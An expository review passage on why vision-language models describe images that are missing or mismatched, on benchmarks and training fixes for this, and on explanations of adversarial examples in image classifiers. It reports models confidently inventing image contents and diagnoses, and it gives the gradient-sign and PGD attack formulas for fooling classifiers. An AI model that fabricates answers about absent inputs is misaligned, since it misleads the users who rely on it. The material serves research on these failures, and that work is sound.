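Qwen2-VL described a person when given a plain patch of colour, or no image at all, and nothing in the pixels can explain this. A vision-language model also receives text and learns in training which answers usually follow which questions, so it can report absent things for a reason that doesn't apply to an image classifier.

People call most of these errors hallucinations, but the word covers different situations. A model may add an object to a real picture, such as a fork on a table laid only with plates and knives. It may report a familiar feature that the picture contradicts, such as four legs on a dog edited to have five. Or it may describe a whole picture that nobody supplied, which is a mirage. Asadi and colleagues distinguish the two terms this way: a hallucinating model invents details within a task that is otherwise as the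 user described it, while a model producing a mirage invents the picture itself. A mirage can still lead to a correct answer. If most chest X-rays are normal, a model that answers "normal" will often be right about an X-ray that failed to upload.

### How a likely answer can outweigh the picture

In the design that *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a learned projection converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside words. The language model then predicts the answer one piece of text at a time, based on the picture, the question and the words already written.

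We can express the relative influence of text and picture as odds. Suppose a user asks how many legs the five-legged dog has. From text alone, "four" is 999 times as likely as "five". The encoder's output favours "five" by 20 to 1, which is real but weak evidence. Combining the two gives odds of about 50 to 1 for "four", or a probability of 98%. In logits, the text gives "four" a lead of 6.9 and the picture reduces it by 3.0. A real network doesn't separate the two contributions so neatly, but the arithmetic shows how a model can detect the fifth leg and still answer "four".

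The prior is reasonable, since nearly all dogs have four legs, but a clear view of five legs should count for far more than 20 to 1. If the picture is missing, there is no visual evidence to multiply by, so the odds stay at 999 to 1 and the model is 99.9% sure of "four", which is more sure than it was with the picture. It could avoid the error only by giving a high probability to a different kind of reply, such as "I don't see an image".

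The early tests measured how often models reported objects that were not in the picture. CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the objects named in a caption with a list of those in the photograph and counts the extras. POPE (Li and colleagues, 2023) uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Some questions deliberately name absent objects that often appear alongside things in the picture, so a model that relies on what usually goes together may wrongly answer yes. Both tests always supply a real picture, so neither measures what a model does without one.

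### Questions with the image removed

Asadi and colleagues measured mirages by writing 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sending them to models with no image attached. The average mirage rate was over 60%. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, gave the text of a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

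Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat applications reported that the image was missing more often than the programming interfaces did, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed this advantage.

GPT-5 scored each response as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed any doubt. This rule could overcount mirages by including refusals on other grounds or bland answers with no visual detail. The quoted examples show that the behaviour is real, but its exact rate depends on the scoring rule.

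How often a model describes a missing image also depends on its training. For its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not complete a task, including tasks with a missing image. Because the test resembled this training, 9% may underestimate the rate for other kinds of question.

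The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts made strict demands, such as "Only output an integer", that left no room to say the image was missing.

A user may also attach the wrong image. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) considered this the harder case in *Detect Before You Leap*. They paired each question in turn with its correct image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of another kind, and a black rectangle, so models should have declined to answer in three-quarters of the trials. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, answered when they should have declined in 57.3% to 75.0% of all trials, where 75.0% was the maximum possible. The best model still answered about 76% of the questions it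 had no basis for answering.

A model that is given the wrong X-ray and describes it accurately has not invented anything. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, accounted for this by giving their judge, GPT-5.5, a caption of the image actually shown. The judge didn't count a response as a mirage if it described that image or pointed out the problem. On blank and wrong images, ten open models had mirage rates of 45.0% to 88.2%, compared with 70.0% to 97.9% under a judge that saw only the response. In Qwen2.5-VL, the only family tested at several sizes, the rate fell from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 28.1% at 72 billion.

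Even the stricter judge overcounts mirages. Two people labelled 420 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge flagged 95.7% of the responses that the human labels counted as mirages, but only 60.4% of the responses it flagged were mirages according to those labels.

### The bias towards disease

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that did not exist, 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common responses, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an image fails to upload, a patient could get an urgent, baseless diagnosis.

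The prompt encouraged an answer by falsely stating that one image was attached and asking for a "final diagnosis". The test also covered only one model. In the main experiment, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality when asked about a missing chest X-ray. The result shows that a model can readily give alarming diagnoses without an image, but not how often patients would receive them in practice.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from which pictures get published and discussed. A photograph of a mole is more likely to enter a training collection if the mole turned out to be dangerous. Disease would then be more common in the training data than among patients, so a model that learned to guess disease would do poorly on new patients. They did not test this explanation by changing the mix of training images.

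### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Guessing alone would preserve some of that accuracy, so the result does not show that models barely use images. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 62.5% of its accuracy. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology set VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of yes-or-no questions in this test.

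The images clearly improved accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% correctly without images and 76.0% with them. Asadi and colleagues say that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. But counts elsewhere in their paper contradict this for Gemini-3-Pro on the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, where it scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, a larger gain of 36.7 points.

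Their most striking result came from a small text-only language model, which they trained on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, takes this as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". The result shows a flaw in the benchmark, whose questions contain enough clues to identify the answers. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore no evidence that a model uses the X-rays, though the text-only model's score can't show whether GPT-5.1 does.

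Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so the method would discard about half of a benchmark even if the text gave no clues to the answers. It also keeps the questions on which text-based guesses are wrong. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions with the images restored, below the 20% expected by chance. They warn against treating such scores as absolute measures.

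GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess than when the image was removed without notice. On MMMU-Pro, the notice lowered its accuracy in 23 subjects, raised it in 5 and made no difference in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model behaving as though it has an image uses hidden clues that it doesn't use when openly guessing. If so, benchmark designers who screen out guessable questions by asking models to guess will miss some. However, the researchers tried only one model and one wording, which also asked for reasons, so the awkward prompt may have lowered performance in general.

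### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model could also ignore an image it was given, and nobody could tell from its answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs of this in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a label from a network's internal activations.

The label had to be indirect. A response counted as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was removed, and as non-mirage if the model without the image responded that it needed one. This method can mislabel answers that used the image. For example, a model can correctly find no pneumonia in an X-ray and also guess "no pneumonia" when the X-ray is missing, so its first answer would get the mirage label.

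Probes could also predict the label from differences in topic or wording, so the team reworded each question four times and looked for pairs in which only one version led to a mirage. They compared the probes with a simple classifier given only the response text. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on the main stream of activations, over three benchmarks combined.

| Model and training examples | Probe on activations | Text-only classifier |
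|---|---|---|
| Ovis, matched pairs | 72.2% | 64.9% |
| Ovis, all examples | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen, matched pairs | 61.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen, all examples | 59.0% | 72.8% |

The probes did better than the text classifier on matched pairs, where surface clues are scarce, but worse on the larger sets. This is modest evidence that the activations contain information about mirages that the wording doesn't. Other probes used the difference between activations with and without the image, and scored 76% to 96% on Qwen's matched pairs. But the labels also came from comparing the responses with and without the image. If the activations without the image include the model's reply, as the described procedure suggests, these probes could directly detect an admission such as "I can't see an image".

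Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes: sometimes the model answers from the text alone, and sometimes it builds a false picture internally and answers from that. They base this on the probes working best on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few clues. On that dataset, Ovis was slightly less likely to give the correct answer when it read the actual question than when it read only "What is the answer?". On MMMU-Pro, reading the actual question made the correct answer about three times as likely. Something other than helpful text must therefore produce the mirages on VQA-RAD. The internal picture is a guess, and the researchers call their evidence correlational. Training separate probes for questions that seem to need an image and questions that don't did not improve accuracy, although it should have helped if the two causes were distinct.

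### What training rewards

Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with questions and answers, and the training loss is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores the picture V and uses only the question Q to predict the answer A. The difference in their average loss is

loss(best without picture) − loss(best with picture) = I(A; V | Q)

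The right-hand side is the information that the picture adds about the answer once the question is known. When the picture settles a yes-or-no question, it adds 1 bit if the two answers are equally common, but only 0.29 bits if the answer is "no" 95% of the time. A model trained on data full of predictable answers therefore gains little from using the picture.

So standard training does penalise ignoring the image, and the penalty is large wherever answers are hard to guess. Across the ten kinds of question that Ahmed and colleagues used, having the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points. The formula can't explain why a model would ignore the image for the kinds of question at the upper end of this range.

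Their stronger argument is that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in training discourages the model from answering in those cases. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it answers about the pictures that usually accompany such a question. Scoring can make this worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that most scoreboards rank models by accuracy, so guessing scores better than abstaining. On a test of factual questions without images, o4-mini would rank above gpt-5-thinking-mini by accuracy, with 24% of its answers right against 22%, even though it was wrong 75% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 26%.

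### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy, called TIDE, trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to pick which of five images belongs with a question. In the second, it sees each of 3,000 questions with four different images: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of another kind. It learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline in the other three cases.

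On 1,000 new questions, TIDE lowered the mirage rate in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models. Rates fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. A separate experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B used only the second stage and varied the examples.

| Training examples | Mirages, black image | Mirages, wrong image of same kind | Mirages, wrong image of other kind | Wrongly declined, right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
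| No further training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Right and black images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Right images with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

The second row is the best evidence for the training argument. Further training on questions paired with the correct images made the model answer almost every question. Learning to refuse unanswerable questions about the correct image didn't carry over to wrong images either, and the model needed training examples of questions paired with wrong images.

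The matching stage has much less support. Used alone on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised the mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a related loss rules out models that ignore the image, but when they trained with that loss, mirages stayed near their original level. The proof doesn't cover the stage they recommend, which uses a different formula.

Getting models to decline also makes them refuse some questions they should answer. In the four full runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model wrongly refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of questions with the right image, up from 2.6%. One run on InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Simply telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when unsure reduced its mirage rate to 7.0%, but it then refused 38.0% of valid questions.

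Miah and colleagues check the image before the model answers, without changing the model. Their detector uses CLIP to compare the question with each patch of the image at every layer of the vision encoder. When the question and image belong together, the best-matching patches tend to match the question more closely in the later layers. The detector wrongly accepted one in ten invalid images, and these errors made up 7.5% of all trials. It needs no training, but it can only block answers, not improve them. Three researchers worked on both this detector and TIDE, so the two sets of results are not independent.

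TIDE lowered the rate of mirages on MMStar, a benchmark built by others, from 38.0% to 5.2% without reducing accuracy. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on what a picture shows, accuracy rose only from 56.2% to 56.7%. Training a model to notice a missing or unrelated picture evidently doesn't make it read a relevant one more carefully, so the five-legged dog would still be a problem.

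### What a classifier lacks

A vision-language model's prior changes with each question. An image classifier receives no question, so any preference it has for classes that were common in training is the same for every picture. The near-certain labels that classifiers give to optimised static depend on particular pixel values found by a search, whereas a vision-language model can produce a mirage without a search or an image.

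Any wrong answer from a vision-language model can be tested by asking the same question with a different picture or none. If a model that reported a nonexistent fork also reports one in a photograph of an empty field, the text is probably responsible. If it no longer reports a fork, something in the original pixels contributed to the error, which may be more like a classifier's.

Vision-language models could have both faults, since they contain a vision encoder. Ben-Levi and colleagues found no trace of mirages in the encoder's activations, but this doesn't rule out faults in the encoder. Their matched pairs share the same image, and the encoder processes the image before the question comes in, so its activations would be identical within each pair whether or not it was faulty.

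## Adversarial examples and the competing explanations of them

Faults in how a network processes pixels are easiest to study when researchers can produce them on demand, as they can with adversarial examples. Unlike a fooling image, an adversarial example still plainly shows its original subject, because its pixels have changed only slightly.

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and about whether the patterns that change the predicted label carry real information about the classes.

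### The definition and the first examples

Let x be an image that a classifier f labels correctly, δ a change to its pixels and ε a limit on the size of that change. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular label t, so that f(x + δ) = t.

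The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The norms can rank the same two changes differently. For example, a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Changing all of them by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives an L∞ norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of 1.52. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both norms. Neither norm measures what people notice, so the definition relies on the assumption that a change within the limit does not alter the correct answer.

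Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by L2 norm, that would make a network give it a chosen label. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the chosen label. In their examples, AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel value, or less than two steps out of 255.

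On small networks trained to classify MNIST digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel were enough to make every image misclassified. Random noise with a typical size of 1 per pixel made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified half of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets that random sampling almost never finds but that lie close to nearly every image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

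### A one-step attack and training against it

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* replaced this slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

J is the training loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The sign of its gradient with respect to each pixel value shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The method moves every value by exactly ε in that direction, regardless of the gradient's size.

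With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. People can see a change of that size, but they can still read the digits, which are nearly pure black and white. On an ImageNet photograph, a change of about the smallest step in pixel value that an image file can store changed GoogLeNet's answer.

Many later experiments use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. It recomputes the gradient at each step and pulls the image back within the limit whenever the total change exceeds ε.

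Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the ordinary image and the loss on its attacked version:

½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)), y)

The program computes new attacks throughout training, because the network's weak points change as it learns. The error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% for one and 90.4% for the other. Random noise seldom pushes consistently against the network's weights, and it often makes an image easier to classify.

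Ilyas and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training more generally, as minimising the average over the data of

max J(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In practice, an attack such as PGD estimates the maximum. The formula does not cover changes larger than ε or of a different kind, such as rotating the image.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports that adversarial training was still the dominant defence and still required a lot of computing. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) states that attackers can reliably generate adversarial examples. The experiments in both papers use fairly small image classifiers, so they don't measure how well the leading vision-language models of 2026 resist attack.

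### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the vulnerability by simple addition. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers each value that has a negative weight by 1/255. Every change now pushes the score upwards, and the total shift is

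150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. They mostly cancel, and the typical shift that remains is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

Both altered images differ from the original by one brightness step at every value, but the aligned change shifts the score 388 times as much as the random one. Suppose the score is one class's lead over another, and the model gives the leading class a probability of 95%, which corresponds to a lead of 2.9. An aligned change that lowers the lead by 5.9 flips the prediction, giving the other class a probability of 95%. A random change with equally large brightness steps moves the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the prediction stays the same.

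With n inputs and weights of average size m, the aligned shift is εmn. The limit ε does not depend on image size, so the shift grows with the number of pixels, provided the weights do not get smaller as images get larger. If m were proportional to 1/n, a large image would be no easier to attack than a small one.

Linear models do have this weakness. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the attacked digits wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are close enough to linear to share it, because designers choose units such as ReLUs whose near-linear behaviour makes training easier. When they moved a digit along the attack direction, the maxout network's logits changed in nearly straight segments. The wrong labels also persisted over broad stretches, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

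*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* rejects two other explanations. The first is that adversarial examples exploit the quirks of individual networks, which averaging several networks would remove. However, an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples made to fool it. The second is that models are vulnerable because they haven't learned what real digits look like. But a generative model that was trained to learn this, and could also classify digits, misclassified 97.5% of its adversarial examples.

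*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within a single piece of the space of images. The paper found that ordinary images and their adversarial counterparts lie in different pieces, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. This rules out exact linearity, but the additive argument only needs a score to climb steadily, which it can do through many pieces if its slope changes little from one to the next.

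A larger gap is that the calculation takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training would produce weights that respond to patterns people can't see.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues propose that networks learn such weights because they improve accuracy. In their terms, a useful feature f is also robust if it still correlates with the label y after the worst permitted change to each image, so that for some positive γ

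average of [min y · f(x + δ) over all permitted δ] ≥ γ.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. The faint camera stripes in the invented cat detector are non-robust because an attacker can add or erase them with one brightness step, which lowers the average of y · f(x) from 0.9 to −1.

To test whether real data sets contain such features, the team built training sets in which only non-robust features could help. They took an image of, for example, a dog and chose a different label, such as "cat". They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the image as a cat, then labelled the result "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

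In one version, they chose the new label at random, so the visible animal was almost useless for predicting it. In the other, they gave every class a fixed new label, so that all dogs were labeled as cats, for example. A network that relied on the visible animal could then be perfect in training but would be wrong on every test photograph. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

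| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the fixed version, the new network was never trained on a picture with its true label. It could recognise real cats only because the changes that made the first network classify dogs as cats contained patterns also found in real cat photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples cannot be just quirks of one network, since the patterns that fool it also help it classify ordinary photographs.

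Some of that accuracy may come from faint traces of visible cat features, such as fur, in the changes. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in the random version. The fixed version provides more convincing evidence despite its lower accuracy, because the visible animal is a much stronger signal than any such trace and leads to the wrong label.

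The team also tried to build a training set without non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of a robust network responded to it much as it did to the training image. Ordinary training on these adjusted images produced a classifier with good accuracy and some resistance to attack. Images made with an ordinary network instead gave good accuracy but almost no resistance. The team took this as evidence that the vulnerability comes from the data as well as from the training method.

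Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) weakened that evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that the resistance was limited under AutoAttack, a more reliable attack method, and that it hardly appeared when they trained networks on the same images with other methods.

It is also uncertain how much non-robust features differ from the features people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small but informative parts of things people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker can alter such a part without changing how the animal looks overall.

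### Adversarial examples that teach a network nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) created adversarial examples without useful features. He attacked one CIFAR-10 network while requiring ten others, trained separately, to keep giving the correct label. Each step moved the image towards the wrong class for the target network and towards the right class for the other ten, in order to exclude any pattern the networks shared.

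He then repeated the relabelling experiment, labelling each altered image as the next class in the list. In the table, the "true labels" column gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs. The "next class" column shows how often it labelled them as the next class, as a network relying on visible content would.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | New network's answers: true labels | New network's answers: next class |
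|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's changes fooled the target network almost every time, but a network trained on the changed images learned nothing useful about the true classes. He calls such examples bugs, meaning faults of one classifier that don't come from the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

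Another of Nakkiran's examples shows how a bug can arise when the data have no fragile pattern. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple rule separates them even after an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of them was robust after one pass through the data. With further training, it memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. To fit a mislabelled white image among correctly labelled ones, the network's output has to change sharply between nearly identical images.

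Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that fixing the bugs would not remove adversarial examples, because networks would still rely on non-robust features. They also argued that training on their own relabelled images leads networks to follow the invisible patterns more than the visible animal. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with PGD, this was true for the L2 attack but not for the L∞ attack.

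Li and colleagues object to calling these patterns useful just because they predict the label, since a meaningless mark added to every cat photograph would predict it too. They require a useful feature to help under several training methods, three of which learn without labels: matching different views of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. After this training, they added a simple classifier and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary images.

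On Tiny-ImageNet, networks trained with labels kept 88.0% of their accuracy when the images contained only robust features, and 64.5% when they contained only non-robust ones. For networks trained to remove noise, the figures were 86.1% and 14.1%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest figure across all four methods was 79.1% for robust features and 30.7% for non-robust ones.

This shows that the non-robust features are specific to a training method, but the test is somewhat one-sided because the researchers extracted the features from networks trained with labels. A network trained to remove noise may have non-robust features of its own. The result also doesn't contradict the accuracies Ilyas and colleagues found, since a classifier trained with labels does gain accuracy from these patterns. The two groups disagree mainly about whether that gain is enough to make a feature "real".

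### More features than dimensions

Neither account describes what an attack does inside the network. Gorton and Lewis, and Stevinson and colleagues, try to explain this through superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. In this literature, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and it is active when the activations point partly in that direction. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from a layer of 512 numbers, which has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so some of the directions must overlap.

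Suppose a layer with two activations stores three features as directions in a plane: whiskers at 0°, wheel at 60° and leaf at −60°. The network reads each feature by measuring how far the activations extend in its direction. Each reading also gains half the strength of any feature 60° away and loses half the strength of any feature 120° away. The network treats a feature as present if its reading is above 0.75.

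| What the image contains | Whiskers reading | Wheel reading | Leaf reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel at strength 1 | 0.5 | **1.0** | −0.5 |
| Wheel at strength 1, leaf at strength 0.6 | **0.8** | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The first row is correct, as would be the row for any other single feature at full strength. In the second row, the attacker has added some of the leaf feature, and the network now reports whiskers but neither the wheel nor the leaf. If the leaf were at strength 1, the layer would contain the same two numbers as for whiskers alone, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

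Superposition works well on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many at once, and in a large layer each needs only a small increase. If 500 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.02 raises the target's reading by 1. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels. Superposition could also explain why the changes look like noise to people, since the features the attacker activates have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

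Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training led the networks to store fewer features and made them more robust. In one comparison, the features of an ordinary network overlapped about twice as much as those of a robust one. Superposition is not the whole explanation, though, since robust networks often resisted attack better than their level of superposition would predict.

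In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness changes superposition, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition in a full-size model. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet18 networks using sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of feature directions. The activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they can think of no other cause. But robust networks' activations might instead vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild however much the features overlap.

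They also counted active features. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated 126 on average and an image attacked with PGD activated 351, an increase the theory predicts. An image attacked with the fast gradient sign method activated only 128, so not every attack activates many extra features in the last stage.

Stevinson and colleagues built toy classifiers in which they could calculate the best attack from the angles between features. PGD found attacks in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This match is limited evidence that overlapping features cause the vulnerability, because the toy networks are linear. The calculated attack is therefore the gradient of one class's lead over another, and PGD follows gradients whether or not features overlap. A better test gave the network as many dimensions as classes, so that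 the features no longer overlapped. All 1,000 attempted attacks then failed.

The researchers then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between the ten classes to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the other eight. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and at 0.16 when it had ten. Narrowing the layer also reduced ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%, so the predictions were most accurate for a poor classifier.

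Weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small, can also make the activations vary along fewer directions, even without a narrow layer. When the researchers increased weight decay in networks without this layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but they do not claim that it is necessary, and they expect its importance to differ between models and attacks.

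### Why an attack on one network can fool another

An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a network it wasn't made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained digit networks on separate halves of MNIST. When they altered images by the smallest amount that fooled one network, the other network's error rate on those images was 5.9%. Enlarging the change from about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1 raised that rate to 43%, while random noise of the same size gave 2.7%. An attacker without access to a network can therefore build a substitute, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the real one.

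According to the linear explanation, networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with another's. Networks should then also agree on the wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested them on two simpler models. When softmax regression, which is linear, also misclassified an example, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which is much less linear, did so 54.3% of the time.

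If attacks work through non-robust features, they should transfer best to networks that learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their relabelled images. The original attacks most often fooled the designs that learned the most from these images. Nakkiran's examples also fit this pattern, since a new network learned nothing from them and they almost never transferred. Li and colleagues found that attacks hardly transfer between networks trained by different methods, which fits their view that each method has its own shortcuts.

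The superposition explanation predicts that how often attacks transfer between networks depends on the angles between features. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on toy networks that represented seven classes in a plane. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to appear in pairs, the arrangements were more alike, and 33% transferred. A stronger pattern of correlations forced nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% transferred.

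All three accounts predict that similar networks will share adversarial examples, so observing this does little to distinguish them. The accounts differ about networks that use the same features but store them at different angles. If shared features were enough for transfer, adversarial examples should transfer between these networks, whereas superposition predicts that they would not. The 5% result for independent inputs favours superposition, at least in toy networks. The 98% result for correlated classes is harder to interpret, because evidence for one class also helps to predict its neighbours, and the networks may therefore have shared non-robust features as well as angles.

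## Whether over-interpretation and adversarial vulnerability are one failure

A network that has learned patterns people cannot see may answer "cat" when someone adds such a pattern to a photograph of a dog. It may also answer "cat" when the pattern happens to occur in static or in a few scattered pixels, with no animal in view. On this account, over-interpretation and adversarial vulnerability are one failure, and a training method that removed the patterns would fix both.

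### The argument from shared features

The argument has three premises:

1. Training rewards any signal that predicts the label.
2. Some of these signals are invisible or meaningless to people.
3. Sparse pixel subsets and adversarial perturbations both carry such signals.

It concludes that both failures come from the same learned features.

The claim about training has the best support. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, in a position that revealed the digit's class. A ResNet trained on these images classified them all correctly. On test digits without the extra pixel, which a person could read just as easily, it got 73.8% wrong because it had mostly learned the pixel instead of the digit.

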